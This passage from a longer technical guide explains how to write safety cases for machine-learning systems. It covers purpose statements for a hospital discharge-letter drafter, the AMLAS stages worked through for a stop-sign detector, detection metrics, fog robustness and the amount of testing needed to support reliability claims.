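| **Decision:** the family doctor uses the letter to decide which medicines to continue | The draft omits a medicine, and the family doctor thinks the hospital stopped it on purpose. |
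| **Exclusions:** does not recommend diagnoses, treatments or doses | A doctor types a question about treatment into the box for editing the draft. |

The line about the family doctor's decision makes an omission look more serious. Someone checking only the text would see a missing medicine as an incomplete list, but a family doctor may read it as an instruction to stop treatment. The hospital might respond by requiring every letter to list the medicines it has stopped, with reasons, so that an accidental omission is easier to notice.

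The finished statement might read:

> The software drafts discharge letters for adults going home from Ward 7. It uses the electronic medication chart, ward notes and test results available when a doctor requests the draft. A doctor who has treated the patient compares every medicine with the current chart, corrects the draft and signs it. The family doctor uses the signed letter to decide which medicines to continue and what follow-up to arrange. The software must not draft letters for patients who are under 18 or going to care homes, and it must not work from paper charts. It must not recommend diagnoses, treatments or doses. Foreseeable misuse includes signing a letter without reading it and asking the software for advice on treatment.

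The statement still lacks a limit on errors, which the hospital would set after analysing the hazards. But it is already specific enough for a pharmacist or nurse on the ward to point out what is missing.

### How purpose statements go wrong

A purpose is too broad to support a safety argument if nobody can describe a trial that the system could fail. The MHRA similarly recommends asking whether the claimed performance is testable. Its example is a product that predicts several unrelated risks, including sepsis and cardiac arrest, which the maker sells as a single tool for "patient triaging". Evidence about sepsis alone would not support that purpose, because the maker has to show that every part works.

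A clear purpose can also become too broad after release, as the maker adds features. The MHRA calls this "function creep". On Ward 7, it might start with a new button that suggests follow-up tests. Comparing the list of features with the purpose statement after each update would reveal this.

A stated purpose can be so narrow that users are tempted to go beyond it. The MHRA describes software to help general practitioners (GPs) detect gall bladder cancer from ultrasound images. The maker intended it for adults aged 18 to 70, but its data came from specialist operators at one centre and patients aged 43 to 79. The maker had to run a study with GPs and limit the claim to ages 45 to 75, which delayed authorisation by two years. The new claim fits the evidence better, but a GP with a worried 40-year-old patient may be tempted to use the software anyway.

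A hospital can check for this before release by counting how many of last year's cases the statement would have excluded. Suppose Ward 7 discharged 1,200 patients, of whom 150 went to care homes and 400 took more than ten medicines, with 50 in both groups. A statement that excluded both groups would leave out 500 patients, or 42%.

Some conditions of use cannot be checked in practice. A hospital may limit a model to "medically stable patients" even though its records have no field for "stable". For each condition in the statement, the hospital can ask which sensor, data field or person would show that it no longer holds. If there is none, the hospital should replace the condition with one that someone can check, such as "no change to the patient's medicines in the past 12 hours". ISO requires developers to define each condition in a vehicle's operational design domain so that the vehicle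 can detect whether it still holds. A limit of 2.5 millimetres of rain an hour, for example, is of little use if the vehicle cannot measure or estimate rainfall.

**Users may ignore a disclaimer.** Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, requires the driver to supervise it constantly. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. It also found that Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient in some circumstances. In 2023 Tesla recalled every vehicle with Autopilot and sent out a software update.

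The update was also meant to address the use of Autopilot away from limited-access highways. According to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, Tesla responded by increasing the warnings on roads with intersections. The company later reported 20 more crashes, and investigators found no difference between the old and new warnings to pay attention. The crash count alone doesn't show how many crashes a stricter control would have prevented.

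Before release, the hospital can test each exclusion by deliberately ignoring it. If a tester on Ward 7 requests a letter for a 12-year-old and the software produces one, the exclusion works only if staff remember the rule. The software could instead check the patient's date of birth and block the request. After release, a disclaimer has failed if usage records show that people still use the software for the excluded purpose.

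## From hazards to requirements and a verified model

Engineers use a written purpose to work out where to look for hazards. They must then turn each hazard into a condition that a model can pass or fail, build a model that passes, and show that it still passes in the finished product. AMLAS, the York method for machine learning, divides this work into six stages. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) set out the first version. The 2025 journal version, by Paterson and colleagues, works through the stages for a self-driving car's stop-sign detector.

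| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The car's safety requirements, and descriptions of the car, its surroundings and the component's job | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its share of the car's safety requirements in the stated environment |
| 2. Requirements | The component's requirements and the same descriptions | Requirements for the model, and the results of checking them | The model's requirements keep the intent of the component's requirements |
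| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements, three data sets and a record of how the team made them | The data is good enough to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | The model's requirements, development data and internal test data | A model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | The team developed the model in a suitable way |
| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements and separate verification data | Verification results and a justification of the data | The model meets each requirement on inputs it has not met before |
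| 6. Deployment | The model, the description of the car and the specification of its computer | A log of assumptions, a check of the computer and integration test results | The component still meets its requirements inside the car |

At the end of each stage, the engineers put their evidence into a ready-made argument pattern. The six completed patterns form the safety case for the component, which consists of the model and the computer it runs on. The engineers can also go back a stage. If the model fails in heavy rain during verification, for example, they may collect more rainy images or change the requirement.

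AMLAS takes the car's own safety requirements as given. The engineers list this as an assumption, which the carmaker must support in the safety case for the whole car.

### Scoping: how many missed signs are acceptable

A car that misses a stop sign may enter a junction at speed. Paterson and colleagues therefore start with the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which engineers might set by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They give no figure. Suppose the limit is 0.1 misses per 1,000 miles, or one in 10,000 miles, and the car passes 500 stop signs in 10,000 miles. It may then miss no more than 1 sign in 500.

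The detector has many chances to find each sign because the camera takes a series of images, or frames, as the car approaches. The driving software combines the detector's results from these frames before it decides whether to stop. At 30 mph a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, so a camera that takes ten frames a second gives the detector about 60 chances.

After considering these factors and the distance the car needs to brake, Paterson and colleagues set three safety requirements (SR) for the detector:

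- **SR1:** The detector finds any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** The probability of reporting a stop sign on the planned route where none exists is less than 1% in each frame.
- **SR3:** The detector places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

SR2 matters because another driver may hit a car that brakes for no reason. SR3 matters because some signs apply only to certain lanes. If a stop sign is on a motorway exit, a car that misjudges the sign's position might stop on the main carriageway.

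The published example doesn't show how the engineers got from misses per 1,000 miles to 95% of frames, so a reviewer should ask for that calculation. It depends partly on whether the missed frames cluster on the same signs. Suppose the detector misses 1 sign in 20 entirely and detects the others in every frame. It meets the 95% figure but misses 25 times as many signs as the limit of 1 in 500 allows.

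The 80-metre distance depends on an assumed speed. A car that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 53 metres to stop from 40 mph and 83 metres from 50 mph. The requirement would therefore suit a car limited to 40 mph but not one that approaches junctions at 50 mph. A reviewer should also ask about the weakest braking the engineers expect on a wet or icy road.

SR2's limit of 1% of frames still allows 360 false detections an hour at ten frames a second. The driving software can ignore them if they are scattered, but an advertising board that resembles a stop sign may cause false detections in 20 frames in a row.

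The wording of SR2 also differs between publications. In Hawkins's version for BSI, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably meant that the detector must report no stop sign in more than 99% of frames without one, which agrees with the journal version. But the wording could also mean that only a false detection rate above 99% is forbidden, so a detector that reported nonexistent signs in 98% of such frames would pass.

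It is easy to write a requirement that is ambiguous in this way. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) requires a small delivery vehicle to "not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1". A reviewer can avoid the problem by asking for a formula. For SR2, the number of empty frames with a false detection divided by the number of empty frames must be less than 0.01.

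### Requirements: from metres to a model score

SR1 to SR3 would apply to any technology. In the second stage, engineers translate them into scores they can calculate for a machine learning model. AMLAS calls for requirements on both performance and robustness, which is the model's ability to handle inputs that differ somewhat from its training data.

An object detector draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object it finds. It gives each box a label and a confidence score. Engineers then compare these boxes with boxes that people have drawn. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, define the usual measures:

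- **Intersection over union (IoU)** is the area where the two boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 if the boxes are identical and 0 if they do not touch. A detection counts as correct if the label is right and the IoU is above a threshold, often 0.5.
- **Precision** is the share of reported signs that are real.
- **Recall** is the share of real signs that the detector reports.
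- **Average precision** summarises precision at different levels of recall. Engineers rank the detections from most to least confident, then work down the list and recalculate precision and recall at each step. The average precision is the area under the resulting curve.
- **Mean average precision (mAP)** is the mean of the average precision for each type of object, such as stop signs and speed limits.

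If a set of images contains ten stop signs and the detector reports twelve, of which nine are real, its precision is 75% and its recall is 90%. Accepting less confident detections usually raises recall but lowers precision.

Paterson and colleagues chose mAP because it reflects missed signs, false detections and position errors in one number. Their first machine learning requirement, MLR1, is an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs. The second, MLR2, requires the model to reach the same score across a table of weather, lighting and sign conditions.

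### Why a score of 0.90 is not enough

A model can meet MLR1 and still fail all three of the safety requirements it is supposed to represent.

Suppose a detector finds the stop sign in 90% of frames, never reports it in the other 10%, and raises no false alarms. Its average precision is 0.90, so it meets MLR1, but it misses the sign in twice as many frames as SR1 allows.

Another detector might find every sign but also raise one false alarm for every nine real signs, at all levels of confidence. Its average precision would be just over 0.90. If the test set has 1,000 frames with a stop sign and 1,000 without, the detector raises 111 false alarms. If each is in a different frame without a sign, the false detection rate is 11%, but SR2 requires less than 1%.

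Position is harder to check because engineers calculate IoU from boxes in an image, while SR3 is in metres on the road. Suppose the car judges a sign's distance by its apparent size, and the detector draws a box with the right centre and shape but only 80% of the right area. The IoU is 0.80, well above the usual threshold, but the sign seems about 12% further away than it is. At 10 metres the error is just under 1.2 metres, which meets SR3. At 80 metres it is more than 9 metres, and meeting SR3 would require an IoU of about 0.97. The car could instead measure distance with a detailed map or another sensor, but then meeting SR3 would depend on more than the detector.

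Paterson and colleagues accept that engineers must justify the threshold, and they propose calculating distances from the images to show that "an IOU that violates the mAP also violates the distance requirement". This would show that boxes that fail the model's test also put signs in the wrong place. But the carmaker needs to know that boxes that pass put signs in the right place, which does not follow.

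MLR1 also does not specify how to calculate mAP. According to Zouzou and colleagues, the most common versions either use an IoU threshold of 0.5 or average the results over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. *USC* (2022), a paper on detectors for self-driving cars, cites surveys that found more than ten variants of the calculation. One variant, which checks precision at 11 evenly spaced levels of recall, would give the detector that misses a tenth of the signs a score of 0.91 instead of 0.90.

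A reviewer should therefore ask for separate results on SR1, SR2 and SR3, at the confidence threshold the car will use. Engineers can still use mAP to compare models during development. In their 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too much on a single measure is likely to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but behave in unintended ways. They also point out that some errors are more dangerous than others. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than misreading it as 30 mph, although both count as one error.

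### Choosing a better measure

One way to choose a measure is to base it on what the next part of the system needs. In the landing system that Zouzou and colleagues study, a detector finds the runway and crops the image around it. A second model locates the runway's corners, which the system uses to estimate the aircraft's position. That estimate becomes unreliable if fewer than three corners are visible.

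Suppose one box covers 90% of the runway and nothing else, so its intersection over union (IoU) is 0.90. Another covers the whole runway plus a margin equal to a quarter of the runway's area, so its IoU is 0.80. The second box has the lower score but is more useful, because it doesn't cut off any corners. Zouzou and colleagues therefore require a box to contain the whole runway as well as reach a minimum IoU. They use a separate set of images to calculate how much to enlarge the boxes so that a chosen share of them contain the runway. The statistical guarantee holds only if later images resemble that set.

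Another approach is to give more weight to dangerous errors. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, do this for the objects that a self-driving car detects. Missing a pedestrian crossing in front of the car is dangerous, unlike missing a car 50 metres behind that is driving the other way. Their score multiplies the urgency of each missed object by the likely severity of a collision. Urgency is close to 1 for an object one second from a collision and close to 0 for an object four seconds away. The worst miss then counts 16 times and the second worst 4 times, so many easy detections cannot hide one dangerous miss.

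A similar score for stop signs could give more weight to signs at busy junctions. But the weights are a judgement about risk, so a reviewer should ask who chose them and whether different weights would change which model passes.

### Data: German photographs for British roads

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. These examples take the place of a detailed specification, so AMLAS sets requirements for them too. They must resemble the inputs the system will receive in use (relevance), have correct labels and measurements (accuracy), include enough examples of each type of object (balance), and cover the full range of conditions (completeness).

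The stop-sign example has five data requirements (DR):

| Requirement | Property | What the developers had or did |
|---|---|---|
| **DR1:** Images are sufficiently representative of those from the car's camera | Relevance | Used a different camera with the same resolution and comparable performance |
| **DR2:** All road signs in the images are ones found on UK roads | Relevance | Took images from Germany and removed those with irrelevant signs |
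| **DR3:** Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Accuracy | Trained the labellers and checked a random sample |
| **DR4:** There are equal numbers of images of each UK road sign | Balance | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and left out some speed signs |
| **DR5:** There are images of every viable combination of conditions | Completeness | Had too few images of heavy rain and added artificial ones |

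Hawkins describes a collection of about 52,000 German images covering 43 classes of sign. Even after removing the signs that British drivers never see, the remaining images all show German roads. Germans drive on the right, so most of their stop signs are on the right of the road, whereas most British ones are on the left. British roads also have different markings and different signs that the model might mistake for a stop sign. The problem is less serious than it would be for speed limits, because the stop sign itself looks much the same in both countries. A reviewer should still ask for a separate test on British images, taken with the car's own camera at its planned mounting height.

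The developers have not fully met DR4, because British regulations define far more than 43 signs. Merging the wildlife warnings makes the classes more equal only by redefining them. This may do no harm if the purpose is to find stop signs, but then DR4 is a poor requirement. A more useful one might set minimum numbers of stop signs and of objects that look like them.

Data can also be balanced in one respect and unbalanced in another. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. Having equal numbers of sick and healthy patients would not have fixed the imbalance between men and women.

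DR5 is also very demanding because, with 43 classes of sign, the 1,728 combinations of conditions become 74,304 cases, more than the number of photographs in the collection. Many of the viable cases will have no real photograph, so the developers added fog with a simple formula, used generative AI to add glare and rain, and checked a random sample of the results.

If the team uses the same formula to add fog to the training and test images, a good score may show only that the model has learned to handle fog made with that formula. A reviewer should ask for separate results on images of real fog, even if there are only a few.

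Labels can also be wrong. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of a model that reads eye scans. Its errors fell by 30% when the researchers replaced three specialists' majority-vote labels with labels the same specialists settled through formal adjudication. A reviewer of the road-sign data could ask how often two labellers draw noticeably different boxes around the same sign, especially when a branch hides part of it.

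### Learning: choosing between models

The developers divide their data into three sets. They train models on the development data and compare them on the internal test data. A separate team keeps the verification data for the next stage.

For the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues chose YOLO ("you only look once"), a family of detectors that find and label objects in a single pass through the image. They started from a network already trained for a self-driving truck because they expected the driving scenes to be similar. Reusing a trained network saves computing time, but a truck's camera may be much higher than a car's, so the development log should include test results that support the choice.

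Training involves chance, so each run produces a slightly different model. Suppose the team trains three models:

| Model | Frames with a missed sign | Empty frames with a false detection |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.8% |
| B | 4% | 0.2% |
| C | 4.5% | 0.9% |

All three models meet SR1 and SR2. The team can reject Model C because Model A is better on both measures. Models A and B are "Pareto optimal", which means that no other model in the group is at least as good on both measures and better on one. To choose between them, the team must judge whether it is worse to miss a sign in a frame or to report one that isn't there. That depends on how the driving software combines frames and how hard the car brakes, so the safety engineers should help to choose and record their reasons in the log.

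If a team trains 100 models and picks the one with the best internal test score, luck probably accounts for some of that model's lead, so its score is likely to be too favourable. The safety case therefore needs results from data that played no part in the choice. A reviewer should also ask how many models the team tried and how often it reused the same test data.

### Verification: testing the model in fog

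A separate team creates the verification data and keeps it from the model's developers. Hawkins and colleagues explain that developers who saw a failure could train the model to avoid that example without fixing the general problem. The verification team looks for realistic conditions that might make the model fail, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Because the data contains so many difficult cases, the model's failure rate on it will not match the rate on ordinary roads. How many images the team needs is a separate statistical problem.

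Fog is especially difficult for the stop-sign detector's camera. To find out how much the model can tolerate, Paterson and colleagues use a method from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*. The method adds haze to an image by blending every pixel with a single fog colour:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × original pixel + ε × fog colour

The haze level, ε (epsilon), runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the image is unchanged, at 0.5 each pixel is half original and half fog, and at 1 the whole image is a single colour. The software tests the midpoint of the range, then keeps halving the range until it has a close estimate of the level at which the model starts to make mistakes.

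DeepCert can check robustness by testing or by formal verification. Testing covers only selected haze levels, so the model could still fail at a level between them. Formal verification proves mathematically that no haze level up to a certain point will make the model misread a particular image. The proof does not cover other images, or real fog that differs from the haze formula.

Formal verification is also hard to apply to large models. Paterson and colleagues' DeepCert study included six models that classify German speed signs. The researchers applied formal verification to only the two smallest, with accuracies of 82% and 85%, and used only 30 images. The proved limits matched the test results for all 30 images. For the most accurate models, at over 98%, the study had only test results.

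The tests still showed things that ordinary accuracy scores would miss. Model 3A was slightly more accurate than Model 3B on clear images (98.8% against 98.4%), but Model 3B was better above a haze level of about 0.7. Both models also labelled a blank image as one particular class of sign, which is why that class seemed almost immune to haze.

### What a fog limit of 0.5 means

In the journal article's illustrative graph, the stop-sign detector's mAP falls as haze increases, dropping below 0.90 at a haze level of about 0.5. Paterson and colleagues say that if haze stays below 0.5 in normal conditions, engineers may argue that the model meets its robustness requirement for fog. If haze can exceed that level, the team could improve the model or, as Hawkins suggests, limit the car to lighter fog.

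However, a haze level depends on the sign's distance as well as the weather, because the same fog hides a distant sign more than a near one. Fog removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining contrast with every metre. A haze level of 0.5 for a sign 80 metres away means half the contrast is left. A quarter would be left at 160 metres, and about 5% at 350 metres. Meteorologists commonly use 5% to define visibility, so this fog has a visibility of about 350 metres.

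In thicker fog, with 100 metres of visibility, the haze level for a sign 80 metres away would be about 0.9. It would fall to 0.5 only when the car was 23 metres from the sign. Gentle braking from 30 mph takes about 30 metres, so the car would have to brake harder even if it reacted instantly. A reviewer should ask for the fog limit as a visibility in metres, which engineers can compare with weather records and include in the car's operational design domain.

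The team's stated aim was to show that the detector performs in fog at least as well as a highly competent human driver. An mAP of 0.90 cannot show this without a figure for human drivers. The team could ask drivers to find stop signs in the same foggy images, although a still image would not fully represent what drivers see on the road.

A reviewer should also check which model produced each graph. Hawkins reports that "Model 3b" keeps the required mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. The DeepCert study also has a Model 3B, but it only sorts 32-by-32-pixel images into seven types of speed sign. It does not draw boxes or recognise stop signs, so it could not have an mAP for stop-sign detection. Hawkins does not explain whether the two models are connected. A real safety case should state the exact model, data set and measure behind every result.

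### Deployment: checking the model inside the car

A model that passes its tests on a developer's computer may behave differently in the car. In the journal example, the developers train the detector with TensorFlow software, but the car's smaller computer needs a lighter version, TensorFlow Lite. The conversion stores the model's numbers less precisely, which can make its results worse. The team therefore repeats the verification tests on the car's computer to check that the detector still meets SR1, SR2 and SR3. If the tests measure those three requirements directly, they could also identify a model that had passed earlier because of its mAP score alone.

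The team also records its assumptions about the car and its surroundings, such as the type of camera and the inputs the model will receive. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector intended only for daylight. The car measures the light level and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. A reviewer should ask how anyone would notice that an assumption no longer held, as with the conditions in a purpose statement.

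Processing speed is an easy assumption to overlook. If the car's computer could process only five frames a second instead of ten, the detector could still find the sign in 95% of the frames it processes. But at 30 mph, the driving software would get 30 results instead of 60 within 80 metres. SR1 would look unchanged, even though the calculation behind it no longer held.

The rest of the car can make up for some of the model's errors. Hawkins and colleagues note that people do not vanish, so if a detector loses a pedestrian for a few frames, the software can assume the person is still there. The same rule would help when a passing lorry briefly hides a stop sign. But it would also make a false detection last longer, so engineers have to test its effect on SR2's hazard.

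The BSI example ends before deployment, so a company using it as a template would have to add this stage. Use can also reveal hazards that nobody listed at the start, as happened with a prostate cancer tool whose developers had to revisit their hazard analysis.

### Models outside the scope of AMLAS

AMLAS was designed for supervised learning, mainly for tasks such as recognising objects and making predictions. Paterson and colleagues say they are primarily concerned with traditional machine learning, not generative models such as large language models.

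Imrie and colleagues had to change several stages to cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Their delivery vehicle learns in a simulator to reach a destination, avoid an obstacle and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The vehicle's own actions determine what it meets next, so there is no fixed set of labelled images. The data stage instead produces plans for training, testing and verification, and the developers have to show that the simulator is realistic and covers enough situations.

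The requirements stage is simpler in one way. Because the model controls the whole vehicle, the engineers can use the vehicle's safety requirements directly instead of a substitute such as mAP. However, they have to judge whole journeys, since a single action may be safe or unsafe depending on what follows.

Language adds hazards that a road-sign detector does not have. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers cars that take instructions in ordinary language. For example, a passenger might tell the car to reverse when someone is behind it. Yu and colleagues argue that earlier approaches to safety cases for self-driving systems do not address such hazards. They add one argument pattern for rejecting dangerous instructions and another for carrying out safe ones, and apply both to the SimLingo system in nine situations, including overtaking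 and reversing. SimLingo runs in a simulator, so the case does not cover real roads. It is also much harder to list everything a passenger might say than to list the driving situations.

On Ward 7, the hospital could still use the first two stages of AMLAS to turn a hazard, such as a wrong dose, into a limit on errors in the drafts. The third and fourth stages would be much harder to follow because they require the team to control the training data and record how it built the model. A hospital that buys a large language model usually can do neither.

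## How much testing a safety claim needs

A hospital that cannot see how a supplier built its model can still test the model's output. The rarer the failures have to be, the more tests the hospital needs to run. The number is manageable for a discharge letter, but testing the most critical systems would take hundreds of thousands of years.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of its inputs, and the result of one test has no bearing on the next. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, so the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually ask which failure rate would give the model only a 5% chance of a clean run:

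(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving for n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean tests, for example, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1 in 125 (the limit for dose errors in Ward 7's drafts) | 373 |
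| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1 billion per hour | About 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

"95% confidence" means that software worse than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). It does not mean that software that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. Suppose a hospital tests 100 models, of which 10 never make a dose error and 90 are slightly worse than the limit. All 10 good models pass, along with four or five of the bad ones, so nearly a third of the models that pass are worse than the limit.

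A good model can also fail the test. If a model makes a serious dose error in 1 draft in 1,000, its error rate is one-eighth of the maximum Ward 7 allows, but it still has a 31% chance of making at least one such error in 373 drafts. The hospital could decide in advance to allow one error, but it would then need 592 tests. If it instead starts with 373 tests and adds more only when the model fails, a bad model gets extra chances to pass, and its probability of passing can exceed 5%.

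After a failure in testing, developers may want to fix the fault and restart the test count from zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing.

### Drawing tests from actual use

The bound applies only to inputs like the ones in the test. Testers therefore need to pick their tests at random from the system's operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that using the system "randomly" does not achieve this.

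Ward 7's purpose statement covers 1,050 patients a year, and 350 of them take more than ten medicines. Suppose the model makes a serious dose error in 1 in 50 drafts for these patients and 1 in 1,000 drafts for everyone else. Its overall error rate then depends on the mix of patients:

| Where the drafts come from | Share with more than ten medicines | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A test set with mostly simple cases | 10% | 1 in 345 |
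| Ward 7 | 33% | 1 in 136 |
| A ward for frail older patients | 60% | 1 in 81 |

The same model narrowly meets the limit of 1 in 125 on Ward 7 and misses it on the ward for older patients. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the reliability of operating systems also differs greatly from one site to another. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

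A benchmark with no defined use has no operational profile. The number of heart disease questions in a medical exam, for example, does not reflect how often a hospital will ask the model about heart disease. Testers can still use the score to calculate a bound on the model's failure rate, but the bound applies only to questions like those in the exam. Ten times as many such questions would give a more precise estimate of the failure rate on the exam, not in the hospital. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers who do not know how people will use a model should analyse a range of representative applications. Testers could then write a profile for each one.

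Someone also has to judge each result correctly. If the pharmacist who checks Ward 7's test drafts misses one dose error in ten, 373 drafts with no reported errors support an error-rate limit of about 1 in 112 instead of 1 in 125.

### Covering every combination of conditions

A system can have a low overall failure rate and still fail dangerously often in rare conditions. The six kinds of condition in the road-sign example give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for every combination would take 1,728 × 2,995 tests, or about 5.2 million. At one stop sign every 20 miles, a car would have to drive more than 100 million miles to encounter that many signs, and much further to encounter enough of the rare combinations. Even then, each combination with a failure rate above the limit would have up to a 5% chance of passing.

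The alternative that needs the least testing is a single claim about all driving, which requires only 2,995 randomly chosen signs. But if one combination of conditions occurs at 1 sign in 2,000, the detector could miss every sign in those conditions and still meet the overall limit. There would also be a 22% chance that the sample didn't include that combination.

Engineers could instead set a looser limit for rare combinations. Suppose 100 combinations account for 99% of the signs on the road. Testing for a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 on each of these, and below 1 in 20 on each of the other 1,628, would take about 396,000 tests, 92% fewer. The overall failure rate could then be as high as about 1 in 670. Whether a 5% failure rate is acceptable in rare conditions depends on how dangerous it is to miss a sign in those conditions.

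The carmaker could also test only the thickest fog if it had evidence that its detector does at least as well in lighter fog. The example has four levels of fog, so this would cut the number of combinations to 432 and the number of tests to 1.3 million. Engineers often reason this way about bridges, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually lacks this continuity, and that its failures tend to come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of one kind of stress.

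Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of tests. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that faster computers had made very long test runs feasible. But they argued that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulator is realistic and whether the software that marks each test as a pass or a failure is right.

### Ten frames may be only one test

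Suppose the stop-sign detector misses the sign in 5% of frames, the most its safety requirement allows, and the camera takes ten frames of each sign. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign in all ten frames is 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If they are fully correlated, as when a branch hides the sign throughout, the chance is 5%.

Most real detectors probably lie between these extremes. Salako and Zhao use a model of correlated failures with two numbers: the overall failure rate, and the probability that one failure follows another. Applied to the stop signs, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.05 multiplied nine times by the probability that a miss follows a miss:

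| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Signs missed in all ten frames |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| 50% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 70% | About 1 in 500 |
| 90% | About 1 in 50 |
| 100% (fully correlated) | 1 in 20 |

The carmaker's limit was 1 missed sign in 500. A detector that only just meets its per-frame requirement will exceed that limit if a miss in one frame is followed by a miss in the next more than about 70% of the time. The calculation assumes that each frame depends only on the one before, so it may still underestimate the risk of missing a sign with graffiti on it, which the detector could fail to recognize at every distance.

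Engineers can write requirements for sequences of frames instead. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, allows two or more misses in at most 3% of all runs of five consecutive frames within 80 metres. The reported results of 0.13% and 2.3% both met this limit. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes an aircraft system that confirms an airport sign only after detecting it in a set number of images from a short sequence. The benefit of such a rule also depends on how strongly errors in neighbouring images are correlated.

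Correlation between test results also makes a run without failures less informative. In the extreme case, every test gives the same result. Salako and Zhao show that a system with a failure rate worse than 1 in 10,000 could then have up to a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether it takes ten tests or ten million.

The same problem affects tests of language models when evaluators write many versions of one task. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that work with a user's files and tools, derives its cases from 76 source tasks. It estimates the uncertainty in its results by repeatedly drawing 76 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keeping the cases from each task together. Treating the cases as unrelated could have made the results look more certain than they were. Suppose each of 76 tasks had ten versions and a model passed all 760. The bound on the failure rate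 would be 0.4% if the versions were independent, but 3.9% if a model that passed one version of a task always passed the others, because there would then be only 76 independent tests.

On Ward 7, the hospital should therefore use a different patient for each of its 373 tests. If it instead asked for ten drafts for each of 37 patients, it would learn how much drafts for the same patient vary, but much less about other patients.

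### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains why testing alone cannot support the strongest safety claims. Its example is a system that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Seeing one failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

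Butler and Finelli then considered two ways around this. One is for developers to remove faults as they find them and extrapolate from the improvement. But the common faults appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the failures of a real program and calculated that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

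The other approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority answer. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But the teams may make the same mistakes. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even versions with nothing in common can fail together because some inputs are harder for all of them. Two language models might both misread the same illegible note.

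Testers also cannot show that the versions are independent enough. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 1.3 years. Ward 7's software is such a system. It drafts about three letters a day but could draft thousands from old records overnight. A pharmacist would still have to check each one, though. At ten minutes a draft, checking 373 drafts takes 62 hours, while checking the 3 million drafts needed for a limit of 1 in a million would take one pharmacist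 nearly 300 years.

The lowest failure rate that testing can support differs from one system to another. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that people cited them for a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, which they had never proposed. They had shown how much testing without failures each claim needs, and left readers to judge whether that much testing was feasible. Engineers can also add other safeguards so that the model itself doesn't need to be as reliable.

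### Starting from what engineers already know

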